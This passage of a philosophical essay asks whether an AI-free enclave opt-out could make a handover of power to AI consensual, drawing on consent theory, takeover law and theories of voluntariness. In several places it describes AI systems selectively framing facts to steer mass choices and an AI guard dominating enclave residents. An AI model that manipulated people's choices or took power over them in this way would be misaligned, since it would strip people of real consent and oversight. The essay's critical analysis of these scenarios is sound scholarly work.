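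| Simmons's condition | Could an AI opt-out meet it? |
|---|---|
| The person knows that the situation calls for her consent | Yes, if a clear notice reaches her in a language she reads |
| She has a reasonable period in which to object and knows how to do it | Yes, if there is a set date; a gradual handover has no such period |
| She knows when the time for objecting ends | Yes, if there is a deadline; this is less clear if the offer stays open |
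| Objecting is reasonable and fairly easy | Ticking a box is easy, but moving house or leaving the galaxy isn't |
| Objecting doesn't have extremely bad consequences for her | It depends on what the enclave is like and who else goes there |

The condition about deadlines conflicts with the need to keep the opt-out open so that people can change their minds and children can choose later. If the offer never closes, silence never quite becomes consent. The council could address this by asking everyone again every ten years, say, and treating silence as consent for the next ten.

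The conditions about how hard it is to object, and what objectors stand to lose, are harder to meet. If Chairman Jones asked objectors to cut off an arm or perform a perfect back handspring, nobody could infer agreement from the board's silence. The council's form is easy to fill in, but ticking the box commits the schoolteacher to moving. Simmons doubts that even a state which formally asked everyone to stay or go, and helped the poor to leave, would get real consent from those who stayed. Most people value home, family and friends above everything else, and can't take them along like books and a television. For many people leaving would be a disaster, "if only a small one". He presents this as a challenge to consent theorists and doesn't claim to have proved that no state could meet it.

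His argument counts heavily against the sealed galaxy, but much less against Bentham's Bulldog's compromise, in which the people who want to live under AI are the ones who move. More generally, silence is poor evidence of consent when the people who object have to move. It would be better for those who accept to sign up and for everyone else to stay where they are. But that is hard with courts and armies, which can't serve one neighbour without serving the next.

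Simmons also separates consent from approval. He thinks an outlaw who hates the government may still have consented to it, just as a man can make a binding promise he doesn't intend to keep. He therefore rejects the argument, which some philosophers take from Hume, that living in a country can't be consent because spies and outlaws live there too. This distinction helps the council, because it doesn't have to show that accepters like AI rule. But the council also can't substitute their approval for consent, so surveys that found everyone delighted thirty years later wouldn't show whether anybody had agreed.

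Using a service is not the same as consenting to be governed by whoever provides it. Simmons thinks Locke confused the two when he treated travelling on a highway as consent. Someone who joins a baseball game may have to accept the umpire's decisions because it would be unfair not to, even though she never agreed to anything. Similarly, a patient of an AI-run clinic may owe the clinic something for her treatment, but her visits don't show that she has consented to an AI-run parliament.

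Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, reads tacit consent more leniently, as a reasonable presumption that a person actually consented, which that person can rebut. This seems fair to people who missed the deadline because they were in hospital or misread the form. But after a handover AIs would run the courts, so the schoolteacher would have to make her case to judges whose authority she says she never accepted.

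### When everyone accepts what nobody wants

Even if the council meets all these conditions, it can't infer from a high acceptance rate that people wanted the handover. The best explanation comes from company law. Bebchuk (2002), in *The Case Against Board Veto in Corporate Takeovers*, describes what happens when a bidder tries to take over a company by offering to buy shares directly from their owners. Each small shareholder knows that her own decision almost certainly won't settle whether the bid succeeds, so she considers what will happen if it succeeds without her. If her shares would then be worth less than the bidder's offer, she does better to sell. Other shareholders reason the same way, so the takeover can succeed even if most of them think the company is worth more on its own.

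Even a small loss from waiting can be enough to push a shareholder to sell. Bebchuk, a law professor at Harvard, imagines a bidder who offers $100 a share and promises to buy out the remaining owners four months later, also at $100. To a shareholder who expects a return of 6% a year, the later payment is worth about $98 today. The $2 difference is likely to weigh heavily in her decision, because the bid is much more likely to succeed whatever she does than to depend on her shares.

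Bebchuk's subject is companies, and the application to AI is not his. To see how it would work, suppose that life in today's world is worth 100 to everyone and that the handover goes ahead if at least half of humanity accepts. (The numbers are invented.)

| | The handover happens | The handover fails |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts | 80 | 100 |
| She refuses | 60 | 100 |

If fewer than half accept, the schoolteacher gets 100 whatever she put on her form. If more than half accept, she gets 80 if she accepted and 60 if she refused. The exception is when the others are exactly one acceptance short, because accepting would then leave her with 80 instead of 100. She could gain 20 or lose 20 by accepting, so she should accept if she thinks the handover is more likely to go ahead without her than to depend on her form. With billions of other forms, she can nearly always ignore the exception.

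Apart from that exception, accepting is never worse for her and sometimes better. The same is true for everybody else, so everyone accepts and ends up with 80. The council can then announce that all of humanity accepted the handover, even though everyone thinks it is a loss.

They could also all refuse, and everyone would keep 100. Anyone who switched to accepting would neither gain nor lose, so the slightest worry that others were about to accept would break the agreement.

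Improving the enclave doesn't remove the pressure to accept until life there is as good as in the AI-run world. Suppose refusers get 79 instead of 60. The schoolteacher now gains only 1 by accepting if the handover happens anyway, and loses 20 if her form decides whether it happens. She should accept if the handover is more than twenty times as likely to happen anyway as to depend on her form. With billions of people choosing, it probably is.

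Accepters might still like AI rule. If life in the AI-run world were worth 120 to them, they would all accept as well, so the council would see the same forms in both cases.

### When refusing depends on company

The value of an enclave also depends on how many people live there. Suppose the council will go ahead whatever people choose, and the AI-run world is still worth 80. The enclave is worth 100 if at least half of humanity refuses, because it then has good hospitals, orchestras and plenty of teachers. If fewer refuse, it is worth 60.

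If everyone else accepts, a lone refuser gets 60 instead of 80, so nobody wants to be the first to leave. If everyone else refuses, a lone accepter gets 80 instead of 100, so nobody wants to be the first to accept. Universal acceptance and universal refusal are therefore both stable, and the same people with the same preferences could end up in either, depending only on what they expect each other to do.

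A person who doesn't know what the others will do should refuse only if she thinks it more likely than not that at least half of them will refuse. (If that chance is p, refusing is worth 60 + 40p on average, which is more than 80 only when p is above one half.) So the council could get everyone to accept, without lying to anybody or making the enclave worse, by collecting the forms first in the countries keenest on AI and publishing the running total.

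This problem is fairly easy to solve. The council could keep the totals secret until the end and let people make their refusals conditional. The schoolteacher could then write that she will move if at least half of humanity does and will otherwise stay. She would risk nothing by refusing, because she would get at least the 80 she would have had by accepting. In reality the quality of an enclave wouldn't jump at exactly one half, and people would want different amounts of company, but each person could choose their own threshold.

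### Asking about the handover separately

To remedy pressured bids, Bebchuk proposes asking shareholders separately whether they want the takeover to happen and whether they want to sell their shares if it does. A bidder may take control only if a majority wants the takeover. If it does, every shareholder gets the same chance to sell at the offered price, including those who voted against the takeover. Shareholders therefore lose nothing by voting no, and the votes show what they think of the takeover. In one version of the proposal, shareholders can hand in their shares "approvingly or disapprovingly", and Israel adopted an arrangement of this kind in its company code. Bebchuk had been analysing the problem since the 1980s, including in *The Pressure to Tender* (1987).

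The council's form would then ask people whether the handover should happen and, separately, where they want to live if it does. The council could proceed only with a majority in favour, and people could choose either home regardless of how they had voted. The schoolteacher in the first example could safely vote against the handover, because she would keep 100 if it failed and could still choose the AI-run world and get 80 if it passed. Everyone in the example would vote no, so the handover would fail. The vote would also have to be secret, since people might worry that AI systems would one day treat those who had voted against the handover less well.

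If we can't tell from the number of people who accept whether people approve, someone has to ask them, and decide who may vote and how large a majority is enough. This is awkward for defenders of the opt-out, because part of its appeal was that the council wouldn't need to hold a vote.

Defenders could reply that they never needed approval of the handover. They claim only that each accepter agreed to live under AI rule given that the handover was happening. This is consistent, but it leaves the handover itself without anybody's consent. Similarly, a tenant whose landlord knocks down her house and offers her a choice of two flats may freely choose the bigger one without having agreed to the demolition.

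A handover to AI differs from a company takeover in several ways. Shareholders chose to buy their shares, can usually sell them before any bid arrives, and joined a company whose rules let a majority decide some things for everyone. They also mostly want money, so a bidder can pay them all the same price. People didn't choose to be born into the world, and some of them would lose things in a handover that their neighbours don't value. A majority vote therefore settles less among human beings than among shareholders. But the pressure to accept is probably stronger in a handover, because the schoolteacher has to put their whole life on one side or the other, while an investor who sells too cheaply usually has shares in other companies.

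### Silence after notice in American courts

American law sometimes binds people who stay silent after a notice. In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of a much larger group with similar claims. In *Phillips Petroleum v. Shutts*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1985, people entitled to royalties on natural gas sued the company in Kansas for interest on late payments, though fewer than 1,000 of them lived there. The people who brought the case sent every member of the class a notice by first-class post, explaining that the result would bind them unless they returned a form asking to be left out. About 3,400 returned the form. The final class also excluded another 1,500 whom the notice never reached, which left some 28,100 people.

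Phillips argued that Kansas couldn't bind people with no connection to the state unless they had actively agreed. The Court disagreed but required safeguards. People had to receive the best notice practicable, describing the case and their rights in it. They had to be able to be heard and take part, in person or through a lawyer, and to opt out by returning a form. The people who brought the case had to represent the absent members adequately at all times. The Court limited its ruling to cases wholly or mainly about money.

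The council could copy the notice and the form. The required adequate representation would be harder to provide, because nobody in the scene speaks for the people who never reply, and the council itself wants them to accept. The council should also copy the treatment of those 1,500 people. A nomad without an address, or a prisoner whose guards threw the letter away, hasn't accepted anything, so the council shouldn't count them in its 97%.

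But the Court had reasons for treating silence as agreement that don't apply to a handover. A silent member of the class didn't have to travel, hire a lawyer or risk paying damages. The claims averaged about $100 each, too little for most people to sue over alone. Anyone who opted out kept her claim and could sue on her own, so refusing left her in the same position as before the letter arrived. Silence seems a reasonable sign of agreement when little depends on it and refusing does no harm, but someone who refuses in the council's scheme may lose her home and half her friends.

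Kansas's highest court had also suggested that, by not opting out, the royalty owners had shown that they wanted Kansas law to govern their claims. The U.S. Supreme Court gave this little credence. Even with small sums at stake, it took the owners' silence to mean only that they had let somebody else conduct their lawsuit in Kansas, not that they had chosen Kansas law.

### Influence before the choice

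A form can be clear, secret and easy to return and still record an answer that isn't the person's own. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, apparent consent may not bind someone whom others have deceived or misled, or who, through no fault of her own, doesn't know crucial facts. If an AI falsely told the schoolteacher that the enclave had no hospitals, her acceptance wouldn't bind her.

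An AI that never lies is harder to judge. Suppose the schoolteacher has had an AI assistant for ten years, and it knows she is afraid of being lonely. When the form arrives, the assistant truthfully mentions that her sister has already accepted, but not that her two closest friends are refusing. Human friends and newspapers also select facts, but they don't all favor the same choice. Copies of one assistant could talk to a billion people in the same week and influence them all in the same direction. When people's choices depend on what they expect others to do, as in the example of the enclave that needs company, even a slight influence might be enough to move everyone from refusing to accepting.

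In *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world*, kh argues that the mere presence of highly capable AI, even benign AI, would change a person's circumstances so much that her life could easily stop being properly her own. If that is right, forbidding manipulation isn't enough, because after a few years of living alongside such systems, people would no longer be deciding from the position they started in.

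*When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook 2025) describes how people could gradually lose the ability to decide for themselves through convenience. They let AI choose their dinner, then their job, then their partner, because it chooses better and they are tired of deciding. Krook assumes that the AI acts in people's interests throughout, and he compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a guardian manages the affairs of an adult who can't manage them alone. We don't usually let people in that position sign away their remaining rights. If Krook's forecast is right, the council would need to ask for consent early, before people lose much of their ability to give it. The forecast may be too gloomy, since people who use calculators have mostly kept the ability to make larger decisions, such as whether to buy a house.

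Krook also warns against treating contentment as proof. Defenders of slavery in the American South justified it by claiming that enslaved people were happy. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, answered that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. Krook goes further and holds that no reward can make up for a loss of autonomy. That seems too strong, since most of us think monks and soldiers are entitled to give up a great deal of autonomy. But they decide while they still have their autonomy, and they can usually leave.

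The council could ban AI systems from giving advice about the form, and give opponents of the handover time to make their case to everyone. But many people would understand the choice less well without AI's help. The council could also show people a record of how the assistants had talked to them about the handover, and ask them whether they stood by their answers. The schoolteacher might read the record, see what the assistant had left out about her friends, and change her mind. If she read it and still wanted to accept, the council would have a much better claim that the decision was hers.

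### People who never had the choice

Nobody can send an opt-out form to a child who won't be born for fifty years. In sections 116 to 118 of the *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke argues that a father's promises can't bind his grown son, because a father can no more give away his son's liberty than a stranger's. He was answering writers who held that people were born subjects of whatever government their fathers had lived under. He gives the example of an English couple who have a child in France. The boy isn't a subject of the French king, since his father may take him away and bring him up as he pleases. Locke thinks he isn't born a subject of the English king either, but is under his parents' authority until he is old enough to choose a government for himself.

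It follows that being born in the AI-run world or in the enclave doesn't count as accepting or refusing, and that children born in either place are free to choose once they grow up.

Locke weakens this freedom by allowing a father to attach conditions to his land, so that a son who wants to inherit it has to join the father's commonwealth. If the council took the same view, an accepter's daughter could leave at eighteen only by giving up everything her family owned, and a refuser's son could inherit the farm only if he went on living without AI. Locke thought such inheritances explain why people overlook the consent that young people give separately as each comes of age. Hume suggested more simply that they never give it. He found it strange that every adult was supposed to have made an agreement that hardly anybody could remember.

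Hume also saw why a new generation can't choose its government afresh. If one human generation left before the next arrived, as with silkworms or butterflies, the newcomers could agree on a government of their own. But human generations overlap, so each person joins an arrangement that already exists. An eighteen-year-old in the AI-run world would choose alone, with her parents and friends all on one side of the border. In the first example, there was at least a remote chance that one form would decide the handover. She wouldn't have even that chance, because the handover would have happened before she was born. An open border would let her consent to where she lives, but asking her whether the handover should happen would be useful only if people could still reverse it.

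Someone born after the council handed power to AI can object that it couldn't agree on her behalf, just as Locke held that a father can't agree on behalf of his son. Some philosophers would doubt that she has any complaint, because without the handover different people would have met and had different children. She would probably never have existed, so it is hard to see how the handover made her worse off. But her objection, like the son's, doesn't require her to show harm, and the council could answer it only by giving her a choice of her own.

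Children in the enclave may know very little about the alternative. In kh's sealed galaxy they couldn't even see the AI-run world, so their feelings about it would rest on their parents' stories. Where people can cross the border, the enclave could follow the example of Amish communities, which baptise people only as adults and often give teenagers some freedom to look around first. A year in the AI-run world would teach a young refuser far more than reading about it. It would also expose her, with no experience of AI, to the most persuasive systems ever built, and many parents would want to forbid the trip. If they closed the border to protect her, they would be deciding for her which world she lived in, and they had left the AI-run world because the council tried to make that decision for them.

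## Whether an enclave is a real alternative

If the council asked everyone clearly, secretly and early enough, but the enclave it offered was a camp on an ice sheet, hardly anybody would say that people who declined it had freely chosen AI rule. We might well say so if they had declined a temperate country the size of Brazil with good schools. Philosophers disagree about what makes the difference, and their accounts of voluntary choice set very different standards for an enclave.

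### What makes a choice voluntary

Nozick thinks having few options doesn't by itself make a choice involuntary. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* he imagines 26 women and 26 men who all want to marry and all rank the other sex in the same order, from A to Z. The two As marry each other. The two Bs would have preferred an A but settle for each other, and so on down to the two Zs, who must marry each other or stay single. Nozick says the Zs still marry voluntarily, because the other fifty people only did what they had a right to do. In his view, other people's actions make a choice involuntary only if those people had no right to act as they did. He says the same of a worker who must take a bad job or starve.

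Nozick's test deals sensibly with part of the schoolteacher's predicament. If most of her colleagues prefer the AI-run world, her school in the enclave will be short of teachers, but they had a right to go. The rest of her predicament comes from the council, which plans to hand over the courts, the army and everything else outside the enclave. On Nozick's test, whether her choice is voluntary depends on whether the council had a right to do that. But the opt-out was supposed to help show that the council had this right, so a defender who assumes the right in order to show that people accept voluntarily is arguing in a circle.

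Serena Olsaretti argues in *Freedom, Force and Choice* (1998) that the libertarian case for unregulated markets rests on a rights-based definition of this kind, and that Nozick's version contains fatal mistakes. G. A. Cohen noticed the odd consequence that, if only wrongful interference makes people unfree, a justly convicted murderer is not unfree in his cell. In *Freedom as the Power to Say No* (2024), Karl Widerquist complains that right-libertarians invite everyone to ignore the force it takes to establish and maintain property rights to the Earth. A handover would also need force to keep refusers off whatever now belonged to the AI-run world. We can't use Nozick's test to decide whether that force wrongs them until we know who was entitled to the world in the first place. To judge the enclave itself, we need an account that looks at what people can actually do there.

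In *The Morality of Freedom*, Joseph Raz describes a man who falls into a pit and lives there for the rest of his life, with enough food and no pain. His only choices are minor ones, such as whether to eat now or later and whether to scratch his left ear. Raz also describes a woman on a small desert island where a fierce animal constantly hunts her. She makes momentous decisions all day, but all of them are about staying alive. Raz argues that neither leads an autonomous life, because autonomy requires options that cover both large and small matters and differ in more than detail, so a choice among hundreds of identical houses doesn't count for much.

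An enclave could resemble either of Raz's cases. Residents of a comfortable habitat where machines deliver the meals and none of their decisions have lasting effects would be like the man in the pit. Residents of a frozen province without medicine would be closer to the woman on the island. Raz's examples also count against some versions of the AI-run world, because accepters who choose only their dinner while AI systems decide everything important are like the man in the pit too.

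Raz thinks many options exist only because other people share a practice. Anyone with eyes can look at birds, but a person can be a bird-watcher only in a society that recognises bird-watching as a pastime. An enclave of ten thousand people could therefore have plenty of land but no way for anyone to spend their life as an oboist or a heart surgeon. The natural environment matters too. Davradou and Wood (2000), in *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics*, argue that Raz's requirement of an adequate range of options justifies protecting the environment. By the same reasoning, refusers would need forests and coasts as well as housing.

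Nobody has a precise measure of adequacy. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, thinks that the conditions for an adequate set of options are much more demanding than people usually assume, and that there is no plausible case for providing everybody with one. Many people already lack adequate options, and it would be unfair to blame the council for that, but it would be responsible for the options it took away. Wall also argues that an environment that supports autonomy has a conservative side, which is in tension with welcoming technological change, and this is a point in favour of an enclave. The schoolteacher spent years learning a job in which one person teaches thirty children, and those skills might soon be useless in the AI-run world.

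Olsaretti's account fits the opt-out best, because it considers why a person chose as she did. In *The Concept of Voluntariness*, Olsaretti holds that a choice is not voluntary if someone makes it because she has no alternative that is acceptable by an objective standard of well-being. Her book *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004) gives the example of Daisy, who wants to leave a city surrounded by desert. Nobody would stop her, but she would die on the way, so she stays involuntarily. Wendy can't leave her city because it has an electrified fence around it, but she has everything she could want there, so she stays voluntarily.

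So a dreadful enclave wouldn't invalidate every acceptance. Someone who accepts because she admires the AI systems, and would have preferred them to any enclave, is like Wendy. Her brother, who accepts but would have left for any decent place, is like Daisy. Both tick the same box, so the council can't tell from the forms who had which reason. It can count both as agreeing only if it improves the enclave until nobody accepts for lack of a decent place to go.

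Under an objective standard, a man can't claim that he had no choice just because none of the houses in the enclave had a sea view. The enclave also needn't match the AI-run world. Life in present-day Portugal is acceptable, and it wouldn't become unacceptable because people elsewhere lived to 200. Medicine is a harder case. Olsaretti thinks that the moral character of an option can affect whether a choice is voluntary. Suppose only an AI-run clinic can cure a man's daughter of leukaemia. He could live well in the enclave himself, but it would be wrong to take her there, so he accepts AI rule. For him the enclave isn't an acceptable alternative, even if its hospitals are as good as today's.

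Beran's hospital patient had no acceptable alternative either, and his promise still seemed binding. But he promised only to keep the hospital's rules during his treatment. Few people would hold him to a promise to obey the hospital in everything for the rest of his life, and the father would be accepting something much closer to that.

### Room for everybody who might come

In "The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom" (1983), Cohen asks whether workers are forced to work for capitalists, given that any one of them might save up and open a shop. He imagines ten people in a locked room with one heavy key. Any of them could pick up the key and leave, but the door will let only one person out before it shuts for good. Nobody tries, so each of the ten is free to leave, but only as long as the others don't. Cohen says they suffer from collective unfreedom, because any one of them could leave but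 they couldn't all leave.

Suppose an enclave can hold 200 million people. If 3% of the world's roughly six billion adults refuse, 180 million will move there, leaving 20 million places for the 5.8 billion who accept, about one for every 290 people. The council can truthfully tell each accepter that there was a place for her, but it can't say that all of them could have refused.

A defender might rightly reply that a cinema with 300 seats doesn't make a town of 10,000 unfree to see a film, but nobody treats the people who stayed at home as having agreed to anything. A limit on places also does no harm if fewer people than the limit would ever want to go, but the council can find that out only by asking while places are unlimited. It would then have to build an enclave with room for everyone who wants to go and, as the example about company showed, enough residents to support hospitals and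 orchestras.

It would be much easier to make an enclave big enough in space than on Earth. kh calls a runaway AI process a massive failure if each living person doesn't end up with at least a thousandth of an equal share of the accessible universe. There are about ten reachable galaxies per person, so a thousandth of a share is a hundredth of a galaxy, and a hundred friends could pool their shares to have a whole galaxy. An enclave on Earth would need to be enormous. If everybody moved to a tenth of the world's habitable land, roughly ten million square kilometres, there would be about 800 people per square kilometre, more than in the Netherlands and less than in Bangladesh. They would fit, but farming now takes up nearly half of all habitable land, so they would probably depend on food from AI-run farms.

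### Being able to leave

A place in the enclave is useful only to people who can take it up. Cohen draws a similar contrast between rights and powers in *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality*. Slavery is illegal under modern capitalism, so everyone has the right not to work for anyone, but only some people have the power to live that way.

The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin applied this thought to women in conservative religious and cultural groups in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002). Some liberals thought that such groups could largely govern themselves as long as members could leave. Okin answered that the women with most reason to leave were often the least able to. Many had less schooling than their brothers, married young, and grew up believing that a good woman doesn't leave. A formal right to leave does little for a woman with no way to earn a living, no idea how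 people live elsewhere and no sense that she is entitled to a different life. *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* (2022) warns that relying on a right of exit is likely to cause vulnerable members further financial and emotional distress.

After a few decades, people in the AI-run world may lack the skills to live in an enclave. Take a man of fifty whose AI assistant has always managed his money, found his jobs and settled his quarrels with his neighbours. He has the legal right to move to the enclave, but he has never compared two contracts or talked to a stranger without help. He might need a year of training before he could live there. Someone who wanted to leave the enclave could be just as unprepared for the AI-run world.

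Kukathas (2013) argues in *Exit, freedom and gender* that the scope of a right of exit depends on the group a person is leaving, the society she would enter and her own role and status. Even if he is right that people remain free to leave when they would lose a great deal by leaving, that won't help the council much, because it wants to treat staying as a sign of agreement. Staying is a poor sign of agreement in someone who couldn't have managed to leave.

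People also adjust their wishes to what they think they can have. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the American Philosophical Association, 2026) notes that we sometimes come to dislike what we know is impossible for us. If a poor farmer hears for years that the enclave is for eccentrics and the rich, he may sincerely stop wanting it and say in a survey that he is content. He would learn more from visiting the enclave than from leaflets, especially if he found out there that the council would pay for the move.

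### Six tests for an enclave

Taken together, these arguments suggest six things to check before treating acceptance as a free choice.

- **Habitable:** Could an ordinary resident lead a decent life there, with some large decisions to make as well as small ones, and could a parent go without wronging a child?
- **Reachable:** Could someone with little money, schooling or family support get there and settle?
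- **Understood:** Do people know what life is like on both sides, preferably from having seen it?
- **Large enough:** Could everyone who would prefer the enclave go there, including those who would change their minds if others did?
- **Secure:** Is there anyone who could take the enclave away, or change its terms, whenever they liked?
- **Reversible:** Can refusers come back, and can accepters leave later?

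Beran, who meant his territory as a last resort, asked only that it exist and that dissenters be able to reach it.

| Offer | Habitable | Reachable | Understood | Large enough | Secure | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kh's galaxy | Probably, but without outside medicine | Only if AI takes people there, perhaps asleep for ages | Partly; AI would influence the choice as little as possible, but nobody could visit first | Yes | Against outsiders, but not against its guard | No |
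| *Sanctuary for Humans* | Yes | People already live there | Largely, if life there goes on much as now | Yes, for people now alive | Depends on whoever made the promise | Unclear |
| Bentham's Bulldog's Solar System | Yes | People already live there | Largely, for the same reason | Yes, though all humans share one arrangement | Depends on AI keeping its side of the bargain | Possibly, if the handover comes early |
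| Tegmark's human-only zones | Yes | Only for people who own or can buy land | Yes, since the neighbours are close by | Only as far as the land goes | Weakly, through property rights | Probably |
| Yampolskiy's personal universes | Comfortable, perhaps without other people | Probably, if everyone gets one | Hardly, until a person is inside | Yes, with enough computing power | No | Only if the AI allows it |

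The offers that leave people in the Solar System do best on most of the tests, mainly because nobody has to move. But they still don't protect anyone from a human majority that invites AI rule in. Tegmark's zones are easy to visit and leave, but someone who refuses AI rule and has no savings might never be able to move in. The land would need to be free for anyone who wanted it, as Locke's empty places were supposed to be.

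An enclave in a remote galaxy would have almost unlimited room, but it would be the hardest kind to understand in advance or to return from. People could try out the life only before the journey, perhaps in a village where no one uses AI. The schoolteacher would learn something about daily life in the enclave that way, but not what it would be like never to hear from anyone outside again.

None of the offers is clearly secure. An enclave can have good hospitals, an open border and room for everyone, and still exist only as long as a far more powerful neighbour chooses to leave it alone.

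### Who guards the enclave

A permanent ban on AI needs somebody to enforce it against residents as well as outsiders. People in the refusers' galaxy would keep doing mathematics and building computers, and over millions of years somebody would probably try to build an AGI. In *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world*, kh admits that the AI enforcing the ban would probably have to stay ahead of the residents forever, so the refusers would escape the power of every AI except that one.

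The exception might be a large one, and even a guard with very narrow instructions might become the most important institution in the galaxy. To stop a student from training a dangerous system in her basement, the guard would have to know what people were doing in their basements. As the residents' science advanced, more of it would bear on how to build a mind, and the guard would have to decide which research could continue.

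The best reply is that a guard who never interferes isn't a ruler. Iceland has no army and has relied on its NATO allies, mainly the United States, for defense since 1949, but the United States doesn't govern it. Icelanders pass their own laws and choose their own governments. The residents of the galaxy could do the same, and the guard would stop them only from building an AGI, which is what they had moved there to escape. If the schoolteacher never tried to build one, she might live there for eighty years without noticing the guard.

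The republican tradition of political thought, which is unrelated to the American party, has an old answer to this. Philip Pettit, its best-known modern defender, argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a person is unfree if somebody else has the power to interfere in her choices at will, even if that power is never used. A slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes is still unfree, because the master could stop him at any time. Pettit calls this domination, using the word more broadly than Adam Bales, who means AI systems actually exercising power over people. In Pettit's sense, the guard would dominate the residents from the day they arrived in the galaxy. It could decide at any time that pocket calculators broke the ban, or that the galaxy would be more useful to someone else, and the residents could not stop it.

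Iceland is in a much better position than the residents of the galaxy would be. It can leave NATO, its many allies would object if one of them tried to take over the island, and American voters can remove a president who tries. The residents couldn't dismiss their guard or call on a rival to restrain it, and they probably couldn't even check what it was doing.

A well-known difficulty for the republican view is that any person's neighbours could overpower her if enough of them joined together, so almost everybody seems to be dominated all the time. New Zealanders already live at the mercy of nuclear-armed states they have no vote in. Some philosophers conclude that freedom depends on how likely interference is, so a guard who will almost certainly keep to the terms hardly reduces it. This is a good point against the strictest version of republicanism. But neighbours have to organise and nuclear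 states have to fear each other, while a single guard far more capable than everyone else needs nobody's cooperation.

Even if only the likelihood of interference counts, a permanent arrangement needs a very low yearly risk. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance each year that the guard turns on the residents. This number is invented, and a real risk might fall once the guard had proved itself. At that rate, the enclave would have a 99.9% chance of surviving a thousand years and about a 37% chance of surviving a million. kh writes of periods longer than trillions of years. For a 90% chance of lasting even one trillion years, the yearly risk would have to be about one in ten trillion.

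kh considers the objection that the AIs enforcing the ban might develop other interests and claim most of the galaxy's resources. The reply is again that people who would trust a self-improving Claude to rule should trust it with this too. That gives the schoolteacher no protection, because she never said she trusted it.

Another defence of the guard is that the ban removes only a bad option. Raz held that autonomy is valuable only in the pursuit of the good, and that bad options add nothing to its value. On this view, if building an AGI would be a disaster, people lose nothing worth having when a guard prevents it. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* argues that both of Raz's claims are too strong, and Wall thinks some people need access to bad options in order to have an adequate range. The bad option seems to matter here, because a community that could build an AGI and keeps deciding not to is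 governing itself on the question its members care about most. The guard takes that decision away from them.

There are several ways to limit the guard's power over the residents. The council could let residents dismiss it by a vote, though a majority could then end the ban for a minority who had crossed the universe to live under it. Several guards from rival makers could watch each other, but the residents would have to hope that the guards never made a deal. Limiting the ban to 100 or 1,000 years, as in kh's variant, would reduce the accumulated risk and set a date for the guard to leave, but only if the guard did leave.

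The residents could also enforce the ban themselves, without an AI guard. According to kh, humanity could still do this today, strengthening the ban as needed, but it is very unlikely to happen because AI companies will probably build something that disempowers everybody first. The residents would start out without any such companies, so their chances might be better. They might still fail after a thousand years or a million, but it would be their own failure.

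Human police would solve the problem inside the enclave, but outside AI systems could still overrun it if it were on Earth or anywhere else they could reach. A galaxy beyond the reach of the rest of civilisation would need no border guards, because the expansion of the universe would keep outsiders from getting there. If the AI that brought the refusers there left nothing behind, they would be free of its power in Pettit's sense as well as in practice, but they could never come back. The schoolteacher's sister could visit her every summer in a zone on Earth, as long as the AI systems allowed the visits and the zone to continue, but the two would never see each other again if the schoolteacher moved to the galaxy.

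## Who is entitled to everything outside the enclave

Even an excellent enclave is a small part of the world. If the schoolteacher moves to one and likes it there, everything else still passes to the AI systems, including things she may have had a claim to and never agreed to give up. Similarly, if a brother gives the family house to a housekeeper and leaves his sister the garden cottage, he owes her something for her share of the house, even if she grows fond of the cottage.

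The online essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes how unequal the division could be. Superintelligent AI systems that cared even slightly about people could let them live very well, because good homes and medicine would take almost none of the systems' resources. Matter would be the only thing in short supply for the systems, so they would keep nearly all of it. The essay describes this as a great loss, since humans could otherwise have grown into something comparable to the systems in charge. But the loss gives people a grievance only if they had a claim to what they lost.

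Some of what lies outside the enclave is privately owned. The schoolteacher owns her flat, so the council would have to buy it from her. Other things are public, such as roads, parks and the army's equipment. For these, a handover is more like a country breaking up than like people emigrating, because emigrants leave behind a country that carries on without them. Emigrants aren't paid for their share of public property, but when Czechoslovakia split in 1993, the two new states divided most federal property two to one, roughly in line with their populations. The rest of the universe, by far the largest part, has no owner.

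### How people come to own what nobody owns

Locke believed that God had given the Earth to everyone in common, so he too faced a problem of consent. A hungry man who picks up an acorn takes something that belongs to everyone, but Locke says he would have starved amid plenty if he had needed everyone's permission. Locke's solution is that a man owns his labour and makes the acorn his by mixing his labour with it, at least where he leaves "enough, and as good" for others. A man who drinks from a river injures nobody, because a whole river remains.

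If AI systems settled one distant galaxy and left billions untouched, the refusers could hardly complain. But the current offers give the refusers one galaxy or one star and leave the rest to the AI-run world. It is also hard to see how anybody could own the rest by having mixed their labour with it. Nozick asked whether an astronaut who cleared a place on Mars would come to own the plot, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. The council has only mentioned the Andromeda galaxy in an announcement, which surely doesn't give it ownership.

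Locke also thought that God meant the world for "the industrious and rational", and that a man who fenced and farmed a field added to what mankind had to live on. AI systems could make the same argument for using starlight that now goes unused. English colonists used this argument to justify taking land from Native Americans, who had uses for it that the colonists didn't recognise, and a refuser might worry that AI systems would decide just as quickly that she was wasting her star.

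Read strictly, Locke's condition could rule out ownership altogether once things are scarce. Nozick imagines that Z finds nothing left to take. Y took the last piece and didn't leave enough and as good for Z, so Y had no right to it. But then X had left Y with nothing that Y could rightfully take, so X had no right to a piece either, and so on back to A, who took the first one. Nozick therefore weakens the condition. Someone may take a thing even if other people lose the chance to own something, as long as they aren't worse off for losing the free use of it. Under this version, a man may not take the only waterhole in a desert and charge what he likes. But a researcher who makes a new drug from common ingredients may refuse to sell it, because the sick are no worse off than if she had never made it.

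The council does well under this weaker condition. People have only ever looked at distant galaxies, so refusers would lose only an opportunity of little use to them. AI medicine resembles the researcher's drug, so the council could keep it from the enclave. Refusers would still have some protection on Earth. For example, if AI-run farms drained a river that supplied the enclave's drinking water, the council would have to make up the loss.

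Nozick's condition also favors whoever moves first. *How to make the future better* warns that a single country or company could grab unowned resources in the Solar System and turn a temporary technological lead into permanent material superiority. Nozick would not object to the grab itself if everyone else could live as they had before, even though they would have lost any chance of catching up.

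### Worse off than what?

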